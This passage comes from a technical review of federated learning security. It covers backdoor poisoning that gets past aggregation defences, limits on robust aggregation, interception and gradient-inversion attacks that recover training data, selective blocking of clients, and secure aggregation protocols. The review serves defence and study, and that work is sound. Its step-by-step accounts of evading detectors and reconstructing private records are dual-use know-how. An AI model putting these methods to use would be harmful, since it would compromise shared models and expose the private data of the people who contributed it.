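These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. The researchers counted a success whenever the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to an input with the trigger, even if that answer was correct anyway. If the chosen answer was correct for most of a client's inputs, that client would show a high success rate even with a clean model. If the model classifies texts as positive or negative, the rate could be around half without any attack. They also ranked clients by a score that includes the success rate, so the top groups were bound to look badly affected.

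Differences between clients' data mattered less for the average client than the theory suggests. With 1% of the clients compromised, the attack's average success rate was 83% when clients' data differed most and 80% when they were most alike. With one of the three training methods, the attack was slightly less successful when the data differed more. Greater differences mainly made some clients much more vulnerable than others.

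None of the four defences tested offered a good compromise between blocking the backdoor and preserving accuracy. With norm clipping, the backdoor still succeeded as much as 92% of the time in some settings. Krum lowered the success rate but reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs by 25% on average. Such a drop is expected when clients have very different data, because Krum uses only one client's update.

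Neves tested a different approach, MIGO, which plants the backdoor gradually. The malicious clients wait until training has nearly settled, train mostly on correct examples, and keep each update within the range where honest updates seem to fall. The main tests used ten defences, including Krum, FoolsGold and several recent detectors. The server picked ten clients per round, and three of them were malicious in each of 300 rounds.

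| What the backdoor affects | Peak success across the ten defences | Success 600 rounds after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| A common class (dogs labelled as trucks) | 72–97% | 0–60% |
| Rare examples (Southwest planes labelled as trucks) | 98–100% | 73–98% |
| A class missing from honest data (dogs labelled as cats) | 91–98% | 77–89% |

Honest clients with photos of dogs gradually repaired the first backdoor, but almost no clients had data that could repair the second. Results for the third are harder to interpret, because a model that has never seen a dog may label it a cat even without an attack. Neves reports that the backdoor's success rate was already above 60% in several such cases when the attack began.

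The defences also rejected many honest updates, which helped the attacker. One defence, FreqFed, converts each update into frequencies, as audio compression does with sound, and then looks for unusual patterns. When Neves tested it against an older attack that replaces the whole model, FreqFed removed every malicious update in 299 of 300 rounds. In the remaining round it accepted all three malicious updates and rejected all seven honest ones, which was enough to plant two of the three backdoors.

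A defence that stops known attacks may fail against one its designers didn't anticipate. A detector called FLShield limited three older attacks on the common class to at most 3% success, but MIGO reached 82%. Neves adjusted MIGO's settings to each defence, which assumes the attacker knows or can guess what the server uses.

Three attackers in every group of ten is a very large share. Neves also tested one malicious client among 1,000, with no defence. The server picked this client about 15 times in 1,000 rounds, rather than the expected ten, and the three backdoors reached success rates of 79% to 97%. The result may be relevant to larger systems, because expected influence depends on the share of clients that are malicious, not on the sample size. But a share of 0.1% is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning, and would mean a million malicious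 phones in a system of a billion.

### A defence that learns what honest updates look like

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, propose a defence for clients with different data. During the first rounds, the server groups updates by their cosine similarity and treats the largest dense group as honest. It then fits a bell curve to this group's similarity scores, using their mean and variance. In later rounds it accepts only updates whose scores fit the curve. The researchers compared GShield with FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean on tabular and image data. They report that it raised accuracy on the class under attack by 43% to 65%.

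This is a sensible way to measure normal variation, but it works only if no attacker is active in the first rounds. The threat model also covers only label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel one class as another and then train normally. The attackers in Lai and Neves shape their updates to fit the honest range, so GShield would accept them. An attacker like Neves's, who behaves honestly until late in training, would even meet the condition that no attacker is active in the first rounds.

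When a model is trained on phones, the clients in the first rounds may not represent those who join later. If few people who write in French take part at the start, their updates may look abnormal afterwards. Widening the range of accepted updates would let theirs through, along with those of any attacker who imitates them.

### The error that no rule can remove

Suppose each of 100 clients has a preferred value for one parameter. Ten report 10 and ninety report 0. If the ten are malicious, the best value for the honest clients is 0. But if ten of those reporting 0 are malicious, the best value is the average of ten 10s and eighty 0s, or 1.11. The server receives the same reports in both cases. If it chooses the midpoint, 0.56, it is off by 0.56 either way, and any other choice is worse in one of the two cases. The error is the same with 10,000 clients in the same proportions.

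Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, turn this argument into a limit on every possible rule. They measure heterogeneity through gradients, which show how a client would change the model to reduce its own error. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest client i and g is the honest average, they assume that

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖²

At the best model for the honest clients, g is zero, so G² limits the disagreement that remains there. B limits how quickly disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point. No rule can guarantee a useful result unless

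M < 1 / (2 + B²)

and even then the guaranteed error can't be lower than

(G² / 8μ) · M / (1 − (2 + B²)M)

where μ (mu) measures how sharply the honest clients' error rises around the best model. In the example with 100 clients, if each client's error is half the squared distance from its preferred value, G² is 9.88, B is 0 and μ is 1. The formula gives 0.154, which is exactly the error at the midpoint.

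The number of clients doesn't appear in the formula, only the attackers' share. The table shows the factor that multiplies G²/8μ.

| Attackers' share (M) | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.143 | No guarantee |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | No guarantee |
| 30% | 0.75 | 3.0 | No guarantee |

For small shares, the minimum error is roughly proportional to M and to G². B hardly matters until the share nears the threshold, where it matters most. If honest clients' data are identical, G is zero and so is the minimum error. Attackers can then exploit only the random noise in training, which the server can reduce, for instance by having clients take more steps per round.

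Earlier researchers set B to zero, which gives the familiar threshold of one half. Allouah and colleagues show that this assumption fails even for fitting a straight line to data. In their example, only one of two clients has data that depend on a parameter. The further the parameter is from its best value, the more the clients' gradients differ, so no fixed G² can bound the difference.

The same example shows what a large B means. Suppose a fraction p of the honest clients have data that depend on some parameter, and the rest have none. Then B² = (1 − p)/p, and the threshold becomes

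1 / (2 + B²) = p / (1 + p)

If 1% of honest clients have relevant data, the threshold is about 0.99%. In a population of 10,000, that is 99 attackers against 99 honest clients with relevant data. If only one honest client in 10,000 has relevant data, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues allow an attacker for model poisoning. This helps explain why a backdoor for rare inputs can succeed when an untargeted attack with the same number of clients fails.

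The theorem covers models whose error has a single, bowl-shaped minimum, so its numbers don't apply directly to neural networks. The threshold also describes the worst case over unlimited training, whereas clipping limits how far attackers can move a parameter in a given number of rounds.

The most important assumption in practice is that the server has no information besides the updates. A server with trustworthy data of its own could identify which of the two groups in the first example was lying. FLTrust uses such data, but it helps only with the subjects it covers, and an operator is unlikely to have collected any for an input that one client in 10,000 has seen.

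## Where updates can be intercepted between client and server

The attackers described so far send malicious updates from clients they control. An attacker could instead target honest clients by reading, changing or blocking messages between them and the server. A system that uses 300 clients in each of 3,000 rounds receives 900,000 uploads and sends out at least as many copies of the model. Google's server typically picked 130% of the clients it needed, which would raise the number of copies to 1.17 million.

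The number of uploads that can be intercepted depends on the number of rounds and the number of clients sampled per round, not on the total number of clients. With ten times as many clients, the server still receives 900,000 uploads. An attacker has more connections to choose from, but each carries a tenth as many uploads on average.

### The path of an update

An update starts in the memory of the client's training program. It leaves over wi-fi or a mobile network, passes through the networks of one or more internet providers and reaches the operator's data centre, where a machine decrypts the traffic. In the Google system that Bonawitz and colleagues described in 2019, one layer of machines accepts connections and forwards the updates to intermediate aggregators. Each intermediate aggregator adds up some of the round's updates, and a final aggregator combines the sums. The new model then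 travels back to the clients.

| Place | Who could interfere | Clients within reach | Can they read or alter updates? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | Malware, the device's owner | One | Yes | Device security, attestation |
| Wi-fi or mobile network | People nearby, the network's operator | A few to thousands | Only by defeating the encryption | Encryption with certificate checks |
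| Internet providers | Staff, intruders, governments | Up to millions | Only by defeating the encryption | Encryption with certificate checks |
| Machine that decrypts connections | Staff, the cloud company, intruders | All it serves | Yes | Access controls, a second layer of encryption |
| Intermediate aggregator | Staff, the cloud company, intruders | Its part of each round | Yes | Access controls, secure aggregation, protected hardware |
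| Final aggregator | Staff, the cloud company, intruders | All | It receives only sums but can alter the model | Access controls, protected hardware |

An attacker at any of these places can also delay or drop messages, and encryption doesn't prevent that.

### What an encrypted connection protects

Apps normally connect to servers over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web pages. The server presents a certificate, in which an authority the phone trusts confirms that a public key belongs to the server. The phone checks the certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys. They then encrypt every message and attach a tag:

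tag = MAC(key, message number, message)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that nobody can compute without the key. The sender attaches the function's output, called a tag, to each message. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. An attacker who altered an update would have to guess its new tag, and with 128-bit tags the chance of success is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. Resending an old message also fails, because its sequence number is out of date.

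Someone who only records encrypted traffic between clients and the server can't read the updates, no matter how many connections they record. In *Fidel*, Enthoven and Al-Ars (2021) call basic federated learning fundamentally unsafe against man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker poses as the server to the client and as the client to the server. This is true of unprotected connections, but TLS prevents the attack if the client properly checks the server's certificate.

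An app that accepts any certificate will set up an encrypted connection with an attacker who intercepts its traffic. Certificate authorities can also make mistakes. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (Gilbert, 2022) cites a fraudulently issued Google certificate that attackers used to spy on traffic in Iran. A developer can reduce this risk by building the server's key into the app, so that the app rejects all others.

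All the phones run the same app, so a missing check would make every one of them vulnerable. But an attacker would still have to get between each phone and the server. Someone on a café's wi-fi might reach a dozen phones, while someone inside a national internet provider might reach millions.

Encryption without authentication does not fully protect updates, as *SecureDrive-FL* (Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers simulated six vehicles that jointly trained a model to recognise ten kinds of driver behaviour. When the vehicles only added noise to their updates, interception cut the model's accuracy to 10.4%, about the same as guessing. When they also encrypted the largest entries of each update, accuracy was 78.2%.

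However, the attacker in this study can encrypt a forged update with the system's public key. The server tests the model on clean data to detect forgeries and discards the whole round if the error is abnormal. If updates carried an authentication tag, the server could reject only the forged one. Every vehicle can also decrypt the combined result, so a vehicle that intercepted another's encrypted update could apparently decrypt that too. Adding clients to such a design increases the number of parties that hold the decryption key.

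### Where the encryption ends

Encryption protects a message on its way to the recipient but, as Gilbert points out, doesn't make the recipient trustworthy. If one machine decrypts all the connections in the example above, an intruder on that machine can read 900,000 updates, while tapping one phone's connection would yield about one if each phone reports once on average. The operator can have phones encrypt their updates a second time for a particular aggregator, so that the machines in front of it only forward data they can't read. Secure aggregation and protected hardware can also hide individual updates from the aggregators.

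Some systems place intermediate aggregators outside the data centre, for example in mobile base stations or factories. If a system has one of these edge aggregators for every thousand clients, each additional thousand clients adds a machine where updates can be intercepted. With a million clients, the system has a thousand such machines, each probably looked after by fewer guards and engineers than a data centre has.

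A compromised edge aggregator can also replace the sum it passes on. If it is responsible for clipping, it can skip that step. The central server should therefore limit a sum of k updates to length kS, where S is the limit for one update. The attacker then has at most the influence of k malicious clients, or 0.1% of the population in this example. Edge aggregators do help privacy in one way, because the central server receives only their sums.

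Vehicles have a similar problem. Gül and colleagues note that a vehicle's updates may cross cloud systems run by carmakers, insurers and other companies, and could be intercepted in any of them.

Wireless sensors often lack the computing power for elaborate cryptography, and anyone nearby can receive their signals. *Securing Federated Learning* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2021) proposes hiding the transmissions. A friendly transmitter broadcasts noise so that an eavesdropper can't tell when a device is sending its update. The noise also slows the device's connection, which lengthens training. Hiding the signal could make deliberate jamming harder, but it protects the update only between the device and the base station. The update still needs encryption from there to the server.

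### What a readable update gives away

An attacker who gets past the encryption has a list of numbers and must still recover the training data from it, which is called gradient inversion. For some models, this requires only one division.

Take one neuron in the first layer of a network. It multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds the results and then adds a number b, called the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

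Let c be the rate at which the model's error changes with z. Since z changes by xⱼ when wⱼ rises by 1, the gradient for wⱼ is c · xⱼ. The gradient for b is just c. After one training step with learning rate λ (lambda), the changes are

Δwⱼ = −λ · c · xⱼ

Δb = −λ · c

so that

Δwⱼ / Δb = xⱼ

If a neuron's weights changed by −0.04, −0.14 and −0.10, and its bias by −0.2, an attacker can divide each weight change by the bias change to get the inputs 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. These could be the brightness of three pixels or three entries in a patient's record. The attacker doesn't need to know c or λ, because they cancel in the division. Clipping the update doesn't protect the inputs, because it shrinks the weight and bias changes by the same factor.

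Training on several examples at once mixes them together. With two examples, x and y, the ratio becomes

(c₁x + c₂y) / (c₁ + c₂)

If y is (0.6, 0.1, 0.9) and the two c's are equal, the attacker gets (0.4, 0.4, 0.7), which matches neither example. But many networks use ReLU neurons, which respond to only some inputs. An input that doesn't activate a ReLU neuron adds nothing to that neuron's gradient, so if only one example activates the neuron, the attacker can still recover that example exactly. Enthoven and Al-Ars recovered an average of 20 out of 30 training images from one client's update this way.

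*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) presents a way to recover many of the remaining examples. Suppose one neuron responds only to example A, another to A and B, and a third to B and C. The attacker recovers A from the first neuron, uses the model to calculate what A contributed to the second, and subtracts it. That leaves B, whose contribution the attacker can subtract from the third neuron to get C.

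With 1,000 neurons in the first layer, this method recovered 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single update, along with their labels. Anyone who knows the model and can read a client's update, including a curious server, can use the method. It works only if the first layer connects every neuron to every input and the client takes just one training step.

### How averaging and longer training help

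In this attack, each neuron can reveal at most one example. If 300 clients train on 20 images each, their average mixes 6,000 images, and a layer of 1,000 neurons could reveal at most a sixth of them. It would probably reveal far fewer, because the attack can't start unless some neuron responds to exactly one of the 6,000 images. An attacker who sees only the average therefore learns less as more clients join the round, but a larger round doesn't hinder one who can read individual updates, whether it has 30 clients or 6,500.

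Taking several training steps on the client sometimes helps too. If the client trains repeatedly on a single example, the division still works, because every step changes the weights and the bias in the same proportion. If it uses different examples, the model changes between steps, so the attacker can't calculate exactly what each example contributed. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack that estimates the gradient at several points between the model the client received and the one it returned. On small photographs and handwritten characters, it reconstructed examples better than earlier attacks that used a single point.

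Modern image models appear to be much harder to attack. The division usually doesn't work on their first layer, so an attacker has to guess an image, calculate the update it would produce and adjust the guess until that update matches the client's. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this on several current models and even told the attacker the correct labels. They concluded that a server following the protocol is unlikely to reconstruct images from well-optimised modern systems, even when the client trains on one image at a time. Of three object-detection models, only one was vulnerable, and only when clients trained it in an unusual mode.

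These results don't contradict those of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, because the models differ. Valadi and colleagues also don't consider attackers who alter the model or who have learned from similar data what the images should look like. They studied only images. But banks and hospitals often train on tables of numbers, and networks for such tables commonly begin with the kind of layer that leaks.

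### Attacks that require control of the model

An attacker who can choose the model sent to a client, as well as read the update the client returns, can recover far more than one who can only read the update. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a malicious server reconstructs records and can prove which ones are genuine. This matters for tables, because a wrongly reconstructed row of numbers can look as plausible as a real one.

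The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then responds to all records beyond its own boundary, and the boundaries are parallel. Subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons leaves only the records in the slice between their boundaries. In the next round, the server divides each occupied slice into thinner ones and randomly changes the last layer. If a slice holds a single record, its gradient may change in size but keeps its direction, whereas a slice with several records produces a different mix of their gradients and the direction changes, so the server divides that slice further.

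In one test, a client trained on 2,048 records from a dataset on personal income. The attack recovered all of them in 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even though it used information about the records' spacing that a real attacker wouldn't have.

The attack works only if the same client trains on the same data for about a dozen rounds. Organisations usually meet this condition, but most phones don't report often enough. The client must also accept the model without inspecting it, and a simple check would reveal 1,000 neurons with identical weights.

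An attacker who doesn't run the server could carry out the same attack by fooling a hospital's certificate check, replacing the model sent to the hospital, and reading the update the hospital sends back. Checking the certificate therefore protects the hospital's data even when the real server is honest.

### What the model reveals on its way back

Intercepting a model on its way to a client is rarely worth the effort in a large system of phones, because anyone who joins as a client receives the same model. But someone who has the models from before and after a round, w(t) and w(t+1), can learn something about other clients, because the difference between the two models is the combined update of everyone who took part.

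*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious client that uses this difference to reconstruct other clients' images. The client also sends poisoned updates to slow training, because a poorly trained model reveals more about its data. The researchers simulated ten clients, each taking five training steps per round on batches of 100 images of digits or clothes.

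A badly chosen defence could improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% compared with no defence. Robust aggregation can do this because it discards updates, leaving fewer to hide each client's data. Krum picks one update per round, so the difference between the global model before and after the round is that client's update, whether the round has ten clients or 6,500.

During the first 20 rounds, stronger noise meant to protect privacy slowed training and led to better reconstructions. In later rounds, it could make reconstructions worse, as intended.

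Yue and colleagues expect this attack to become harder under plain averaging as the number of clients grows. A single phone would also rarely receive two successive models. But if 300 clients are sampled each round, an attacker who controls 1% of all clients has at least one in about 95% of rounds, and so would receive most pairs of successive models.

### Laboratory attacks and real incidents

All these reconstructions come from experiments. None of the studies documents anyone stealing training data from a working federated system by intercepting updates. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, because an eavesdropper who only reads updates leaves few traces.

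The risk has already affected decisions, however. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model. With only two participants, each can subtract its own contribution from the average to get the other's update, whereas with 50 participants the subtraction would leave a mixture of the other 49 updates. Nobody had reported a leak, but the providers did not extend the project.

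Reading other clients' updates can also help an attacker damage the model. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that a malicious client who could read everyone else's updates could choose the next model. Suppose two clients send +0.3 and +0.5, and the third wants the average to be −1. It sends −3.8, because (0.3 + 0.5 − 3.8) / 3 = −1. Clipping prevents such a large update, but the attacker could still use what it read to disguise a smaller one.

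### What remains visible despite encryption

An observer who can't read an update can still see when a client sends it and how large it is. *FLARE* (2025) describes a way to identify the type of model from such patterns in wi-fi traffic. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) also describes a way to identify the type of model, and to infer whether clients are training on text, sound or video.

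*FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) did the same on a 5G mobile network, where an outsider can't see separate data packets. A 5G base station broadcasts unencrypted instructions that tell each phone when to transmit and how much. These reveal a burst of traffic when the model arrives, a pause while the phone trains and another burst when it uploads. The size of the upload indicates how many parameters the model has, and the length of the pause indicates how much computation it needs.

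The network gives a phone a new temporary identifier each time it reconnects. The researchers used timing to link these identifiers. Two identifiers active at once must belong to different phones, and a new one that appears just after another vanishes probably belongs to the same phone. Their program could distinguish three broad types of neural network from five minutes of observation, with an average F1 score of 0.930.

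The test used three clients and a private base station. In a busy cell, other traffic would make the task harder. Phones that train only on unmetered wi-fi would not normally show up in mobile signals, although vehicles might. In an open system, an attacker can learn the type of model more easily by becoming a client, so this kind of leak matters most for closed groups that outsiders can't join, such as a company's robots. Padding every upload to the same size and adding random delays would hide some of the pattern, but would also increase the amount of data sent and slow each round.

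### Blocking selected clients

An attacker can block updates without decrypting them by jamming a radio signal, taking over a router or redirecting internet traffic. Delaying an update may be enough, because the server drops updates that arrive late. Honest phones are often late too, so a few more late updates would attract little attention.

Random blocking does little harm. Suppose an attacker controls a share M of the updates and blocks a fraction d of the honest ones. Its share of those that arrive is

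M / (M + (1 − M)(1 − d))

If M is 1%, blocking a tenth of the honest updates raises the attacker's share to only 1.1%. To raise it to 9%, the attacker would have to block 90% of the honest updates, and the operator would surely notice.

Choosing the right clients is much more effective, as Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) found in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*. Their attacker wants the model to fail on one class of data. It sees which clients take part in each round but can't read their updates. It also joins as a client, so it receives every new model and can measure the model's error L on its own examples of that class. For each client i, it calculates

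score(i) = average of L(w(t)) − L(w(t+1)) over the rounds in which i took part

A client with a high score tends to be present when the model improves on the target class, so it probably has relevant data. After 30 rounds, the attacker starts blocking the clients with the highest scores.

The researchers simulated 60 clients training a model to sort encyclopaedia articles by topic, with ten clients taking part in each of 200 rounds. Only 15 clients had articles on the target topic. Accuracy on that topic was 53% without an attack, 6% when five selected clients were blocked, and 54% when five random clients were blocked. Across the encrypted tests, the model's overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

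The attack was weaker on handwritten digits, where the attacker had more trouble finding the clients that had the target digit. In a system of 100 clients, 15 of which had that digit, blocking five reduced accuracy only from 80% to 78%. On pictures of clothing, an attacker who could observe only 20 of 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44% relative to its normal level.

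Clipping doesn't help against blocking, because the attacker removes updates instead of adding them. Severi and colleagues propose that the server calculate the same scores and pick high-scoring clients more often. In another test on text, the attack reduced accuracy on the target class from 87% to 17%. With this defence, accuracy reached 96%, higher than before the attack. But the server has to recognise returning clients, which large phone systems are designed not to do.

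The attacker also has to recognise the clients, perhaps by their internet addresses. In the simulation with 60 clients, each took part in about 33 of the 200 rounds. If a phone sends only one update, the attacker can observe it only once, and by then the update has already arrived. A large population therefore makes it much harder to find and block individual clients.

Having many clients offers less protection when people with similar data share a network. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government could censor a minority language in a keyboard model by blocking updates. If most speakers live in one region, the government can block training traffic from the whole region, however many phones it has, without scoring individual clients.

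## How secure aggregation hides attackers as well as data

Most methods of reconstructing a client's data need to read that client's update. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, but nearly every defence against poisoning needs to read them too. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the protocol that Google built into its phone system. The protocol reveals only the sum of the updates to the server.

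### Masks that cancel out

The three clients in the first example had updates of +0.3, +0.5 and −0.1. The protocol uses whole numbers, so each client multiplies its update by ten, which gives 3, 5 and −1. The protocol's numbers also wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If it uses the numbers 0 to 99, then 207 becomes 7 and −1 becomes 99.

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. Suppose A and B agree on 42, A and C on 17, and B and C on 88. One member of each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

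A sends 3 + 42 + 17 = 62

B sends 5 − 42 + 88 = 51

C sends −1 − 17 − 88 = −106, which is 94 on the circle

The server adds 62, 51 and 94 and gets 207, which wraps around to 7, the sum of the updates 3, 5 and −1. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once. The server can't learn anything about A's update from 62 alone, because any other update could have produced 62 with a different mask, and all masks are equally likely.

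If the server computes a weighted mean, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples and masks both the result and the number. This hides the number of examples from the server too, so the server can't detect a client that reports 20,000 examples when it has 200.

A real update may contain a million numbers, each of which needs its own masks. Clients generate these masks from shared seeds rather than sending them to each other. Each client publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key. Two clients get the same seed when each combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and the server can't calculate that seed from the public keys alone. Both clients then feed the seed into a pseudorandom generator, which produces the same million masks for each of them.

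### When a client drops out

Suppose C disconnects before sending its masked update. A and B have already included their masks with C, so the server gets 62 + 51 = 113, which is 13 on the circle, instead of 8. The error of 5 is the sum of C's two masks, since 17 + 88 = 105, which is 5 on the circle.

So that the server can repair this, each client splits its secret key into shares and gives one to every other client. In the simplest case, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but one point reveals nothing about it. With more complicated curves, the protocol can require any number of shares, t, to recover the secret. If C disappears, the server collects t shares of C's key, recalculates C's masks and removes them from the sum.

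But C may only have been slow. If its 94 arrives after the server has recovered C's key, the server can add 17 and 88 back and get 199, or −1, which is C's update. A dishonest server could do this to any client by pretending it had dropped out.

Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and shares the mask's seed in the same way. If C's private mask is 30, C sends 24 instead of 94. The server can ask the other clients for shares of a client's secret key if that client dropped out, or of its private seed if its update arrived. Honest clients never provide both for the same client, so at least one kind of mask stays on each update.

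The complete protocol has four stages:

1. Each client sends its public keys, and the server forwards them to the others.
2. Each client splits its secret key and private seed into shares and encrypts each share for its recipient. The server forwards the shares without being able to read them.
3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived, collects the shares it needs and removes the remaining masks from the sum.

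A stricter version has clients sign the list of received updates before the last stage. This makes it harder for a server to tell some clients that C dropped out and others that it didn't.

With 300 clients and a threshold of t = 201, the updates stay secret even if the server colludes with up to 99 clients. The protocol still works if up to 99 clients drop out.

### What the server can no longer check

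Suppose C is malicious and sends −40 instead of −1. After the pairwise masks are added, the server receives 55 from C instead of 94, and the two numbers look equally random. The sum is −32 instead of 7. With only three clients, the server might notice that something is wrong, but it couldn't tell which client was responsible.

With many clients, a malicious update may go unnoticed even in the sum. If honest updates vary independently in some parameter with standard deviation σ, the sum of n updates has a standard deviation of about σ√n. A malicious change must therefore be √n times as large to stand out in the sum as clearly as it would in a single update. That is about 17 times with 300 clients and 100 times with 10,000.

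The attacker can also send much larger values than honest clients do. The range of numbers used in secure aggregation must be large enough to hold the sum of all clients' values, and nothing stops one client from using the whole range. If each of 300 clients is supposed to send at most 1,000, the range must allow for a sum of 300,000, so a single attacker can send a value large enough to cancel out everyone else's.

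Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates, so the server can't clip them. It can ask clients to clip their own updates, but an attacker will ignore the request. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum also need individual updates, as do detectors such as FoolsGold, FLDetector and SafeFL. The server can still test the new model, but such tests often miss backdoors, as earlier sections explained.

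Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2017, writing that the server could recognise an obviously malformed sum and repeat the round with other clients, but would find it hard to detect a client that, for example, doubled its values. A malicious client can also stop a round by sending malformed messages that make too many other clients quit. If each round sampled as many phones as the rounds for Google's Japanese keyboard model did, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of all phones could in principle spoil nearly half of the rounds.

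### Why Google split its rounds into groups

A group of n clients has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 44,850 for 300 clients and about 50 million for 10,000. Dropouts especially increase the server's computation, because for each missing client the server has to recalculate the masks that client shared with every remaining client. The table shows the server's computing time in the 2017 tests, which used updates with 100,000 entries and a single processor thread.

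| Clients | No dropouts | 10% drop out | 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 seconds | 62 seconds | 143 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.9 seconds | 181 seconds | 414 seconds |

If 10% of 1,000 clients drop out, the server recalculates 100 × 900 = 90,000 masks. With 10,000 clients and the same dropout rate, it would recalculate 9 million, which would take about five hours at the same speed. The tests assumed that clients drop out at the worst moment, after sharing their keys but before sending their updates.

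The overhead for each client was modest. With 1,000 clients, each needed 1.7 seconds of computing time. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, masking increased each client's traffic by a factor of 1.73.

The production system that Bonawitz and colleagues described in 2019 therefore ran secure aggregation within groups of hundreds, then added up the group sums without secure aggregation. A round of 6,000 phones in 20 groups of 300 needs 897,000 pairs of phones, while a single group would need about 18 million. Each update is hidden among 299 others instead of 5,999.

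Splitting clients into groups also limits sabotage. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, only about 3% of groups of 300 contain an attacker. If a group's sum is implausible, the server can discard it and lose 300 updates instead of the whole round. But a malicious update of normal length would barely change the group's sum, so this helps only against crude attacks.

### Cheaper protocols

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* presents a protocol in which each client shares masks with only a few others instead of with everyone. If the server follows the rules, a billion clients can take part, each doing about as much work as a client in the 2017 protocol did with a thousand participants. A version with stronger protection against the server has each of 10,000 clients communicate with 3% of the others, which makes about 1.5 million pairs instead of 50 million.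 This version guarantees that each update is added to at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of clients are corrupt and 5% drop out.

Phones still have to stay online for several stages. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. Each client sends one message whenever it is ready, and a committee of other parties helps decrypt the total.

Protocols of this kind use encryption in which adding up the encrypted updates also adds up their keys. As a toy example, let each mask be 7 times the client's secret key, with keys of 12, 9 and 30 for A, B and C. The masks are 84, 63 and 10 on the circle, so the clients send 87, 68 and 9, which add up to 64. The keys add up to 51, and 7 × 51 is 57 on the circle. Subtracting 57 from 64 leaves 7, the correct sum. The server needs only the sum of the keys, which the committee can help it recover without revealing any single key.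 Keys are much shorter than updates, so the committee's work needn't grow with the size of the model. In a real protocol, small random errors stop anyone from working out a key from its mask.

However, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *WillowFold* that the committee's total work in Willow grows in proportion to the number of clients. Their version lets committee members check the aggregation of 8 million clients in under a second, using a proof of less than 60 kilobytes. It also reduces what the server must store per client from 1.5 kilobytes to 4 bytes, or from 12 gigabytes to 32 megabytes for 8 million clients.

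Google announced its own one-message system in May 2026. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that Google's earlier protocols had limited use because phones had to stay online. The new system also runs on protected processors, and the data would stay encrypted even if that hardware failed. Google announced it as a way to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work, and didn't mention training models.

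Researchers disagree about how much computing another one-message protocol requires. In *OPA*, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2024) report that the server needs less than a second of computing even as the number of clients grows. *DisAgg* argues that OPA requires substantial computing from both server and clients, and proposes having a small committee of clients add up the updates.

More efficient protocols make it practical to combine far more clients in a single sum. This improves privacy, but it also removes the group sums that the server could compare. If clients don't have to prove anything about their updates, one wildly out-of-range value could then ruin a sum over millions of clients.

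### Proving that a hidden update is short

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In secure aggregation, a client can use one to prove that its hidden update is no longer than the clipping limit S. The client first sends a commitment, which fixes the update without revealing it. It then proves that the committed update is within this limit and that its masked or encrypted message contains the same update.

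One method uses binary digits to prove that an update is short enough. Suppose S is 5, so the squared length may be at most 25. The update (3, −2) has a squared length of 13, which leaves 12, or 1100 in binary. The client commits to these digits and proves that each is 0 or 1 and that together they represent 25 minus the squared length. The update (3, 5) has a squared length of 34, which leaves −9. No binary digits represent −9 in this way, and on the protocol's circle −9 becomes a huge number with more digits than the proof allows.

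*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes a proof of this type that also covers the masks. If C subtracted 18 where A had added 17, the total would be off by 1, and checking only that all the masks cancel wouldn't reveal which client was at fault. The paper's proof also checks that the two members of each pair used the same mask, which identifies the client that used the wrong one.

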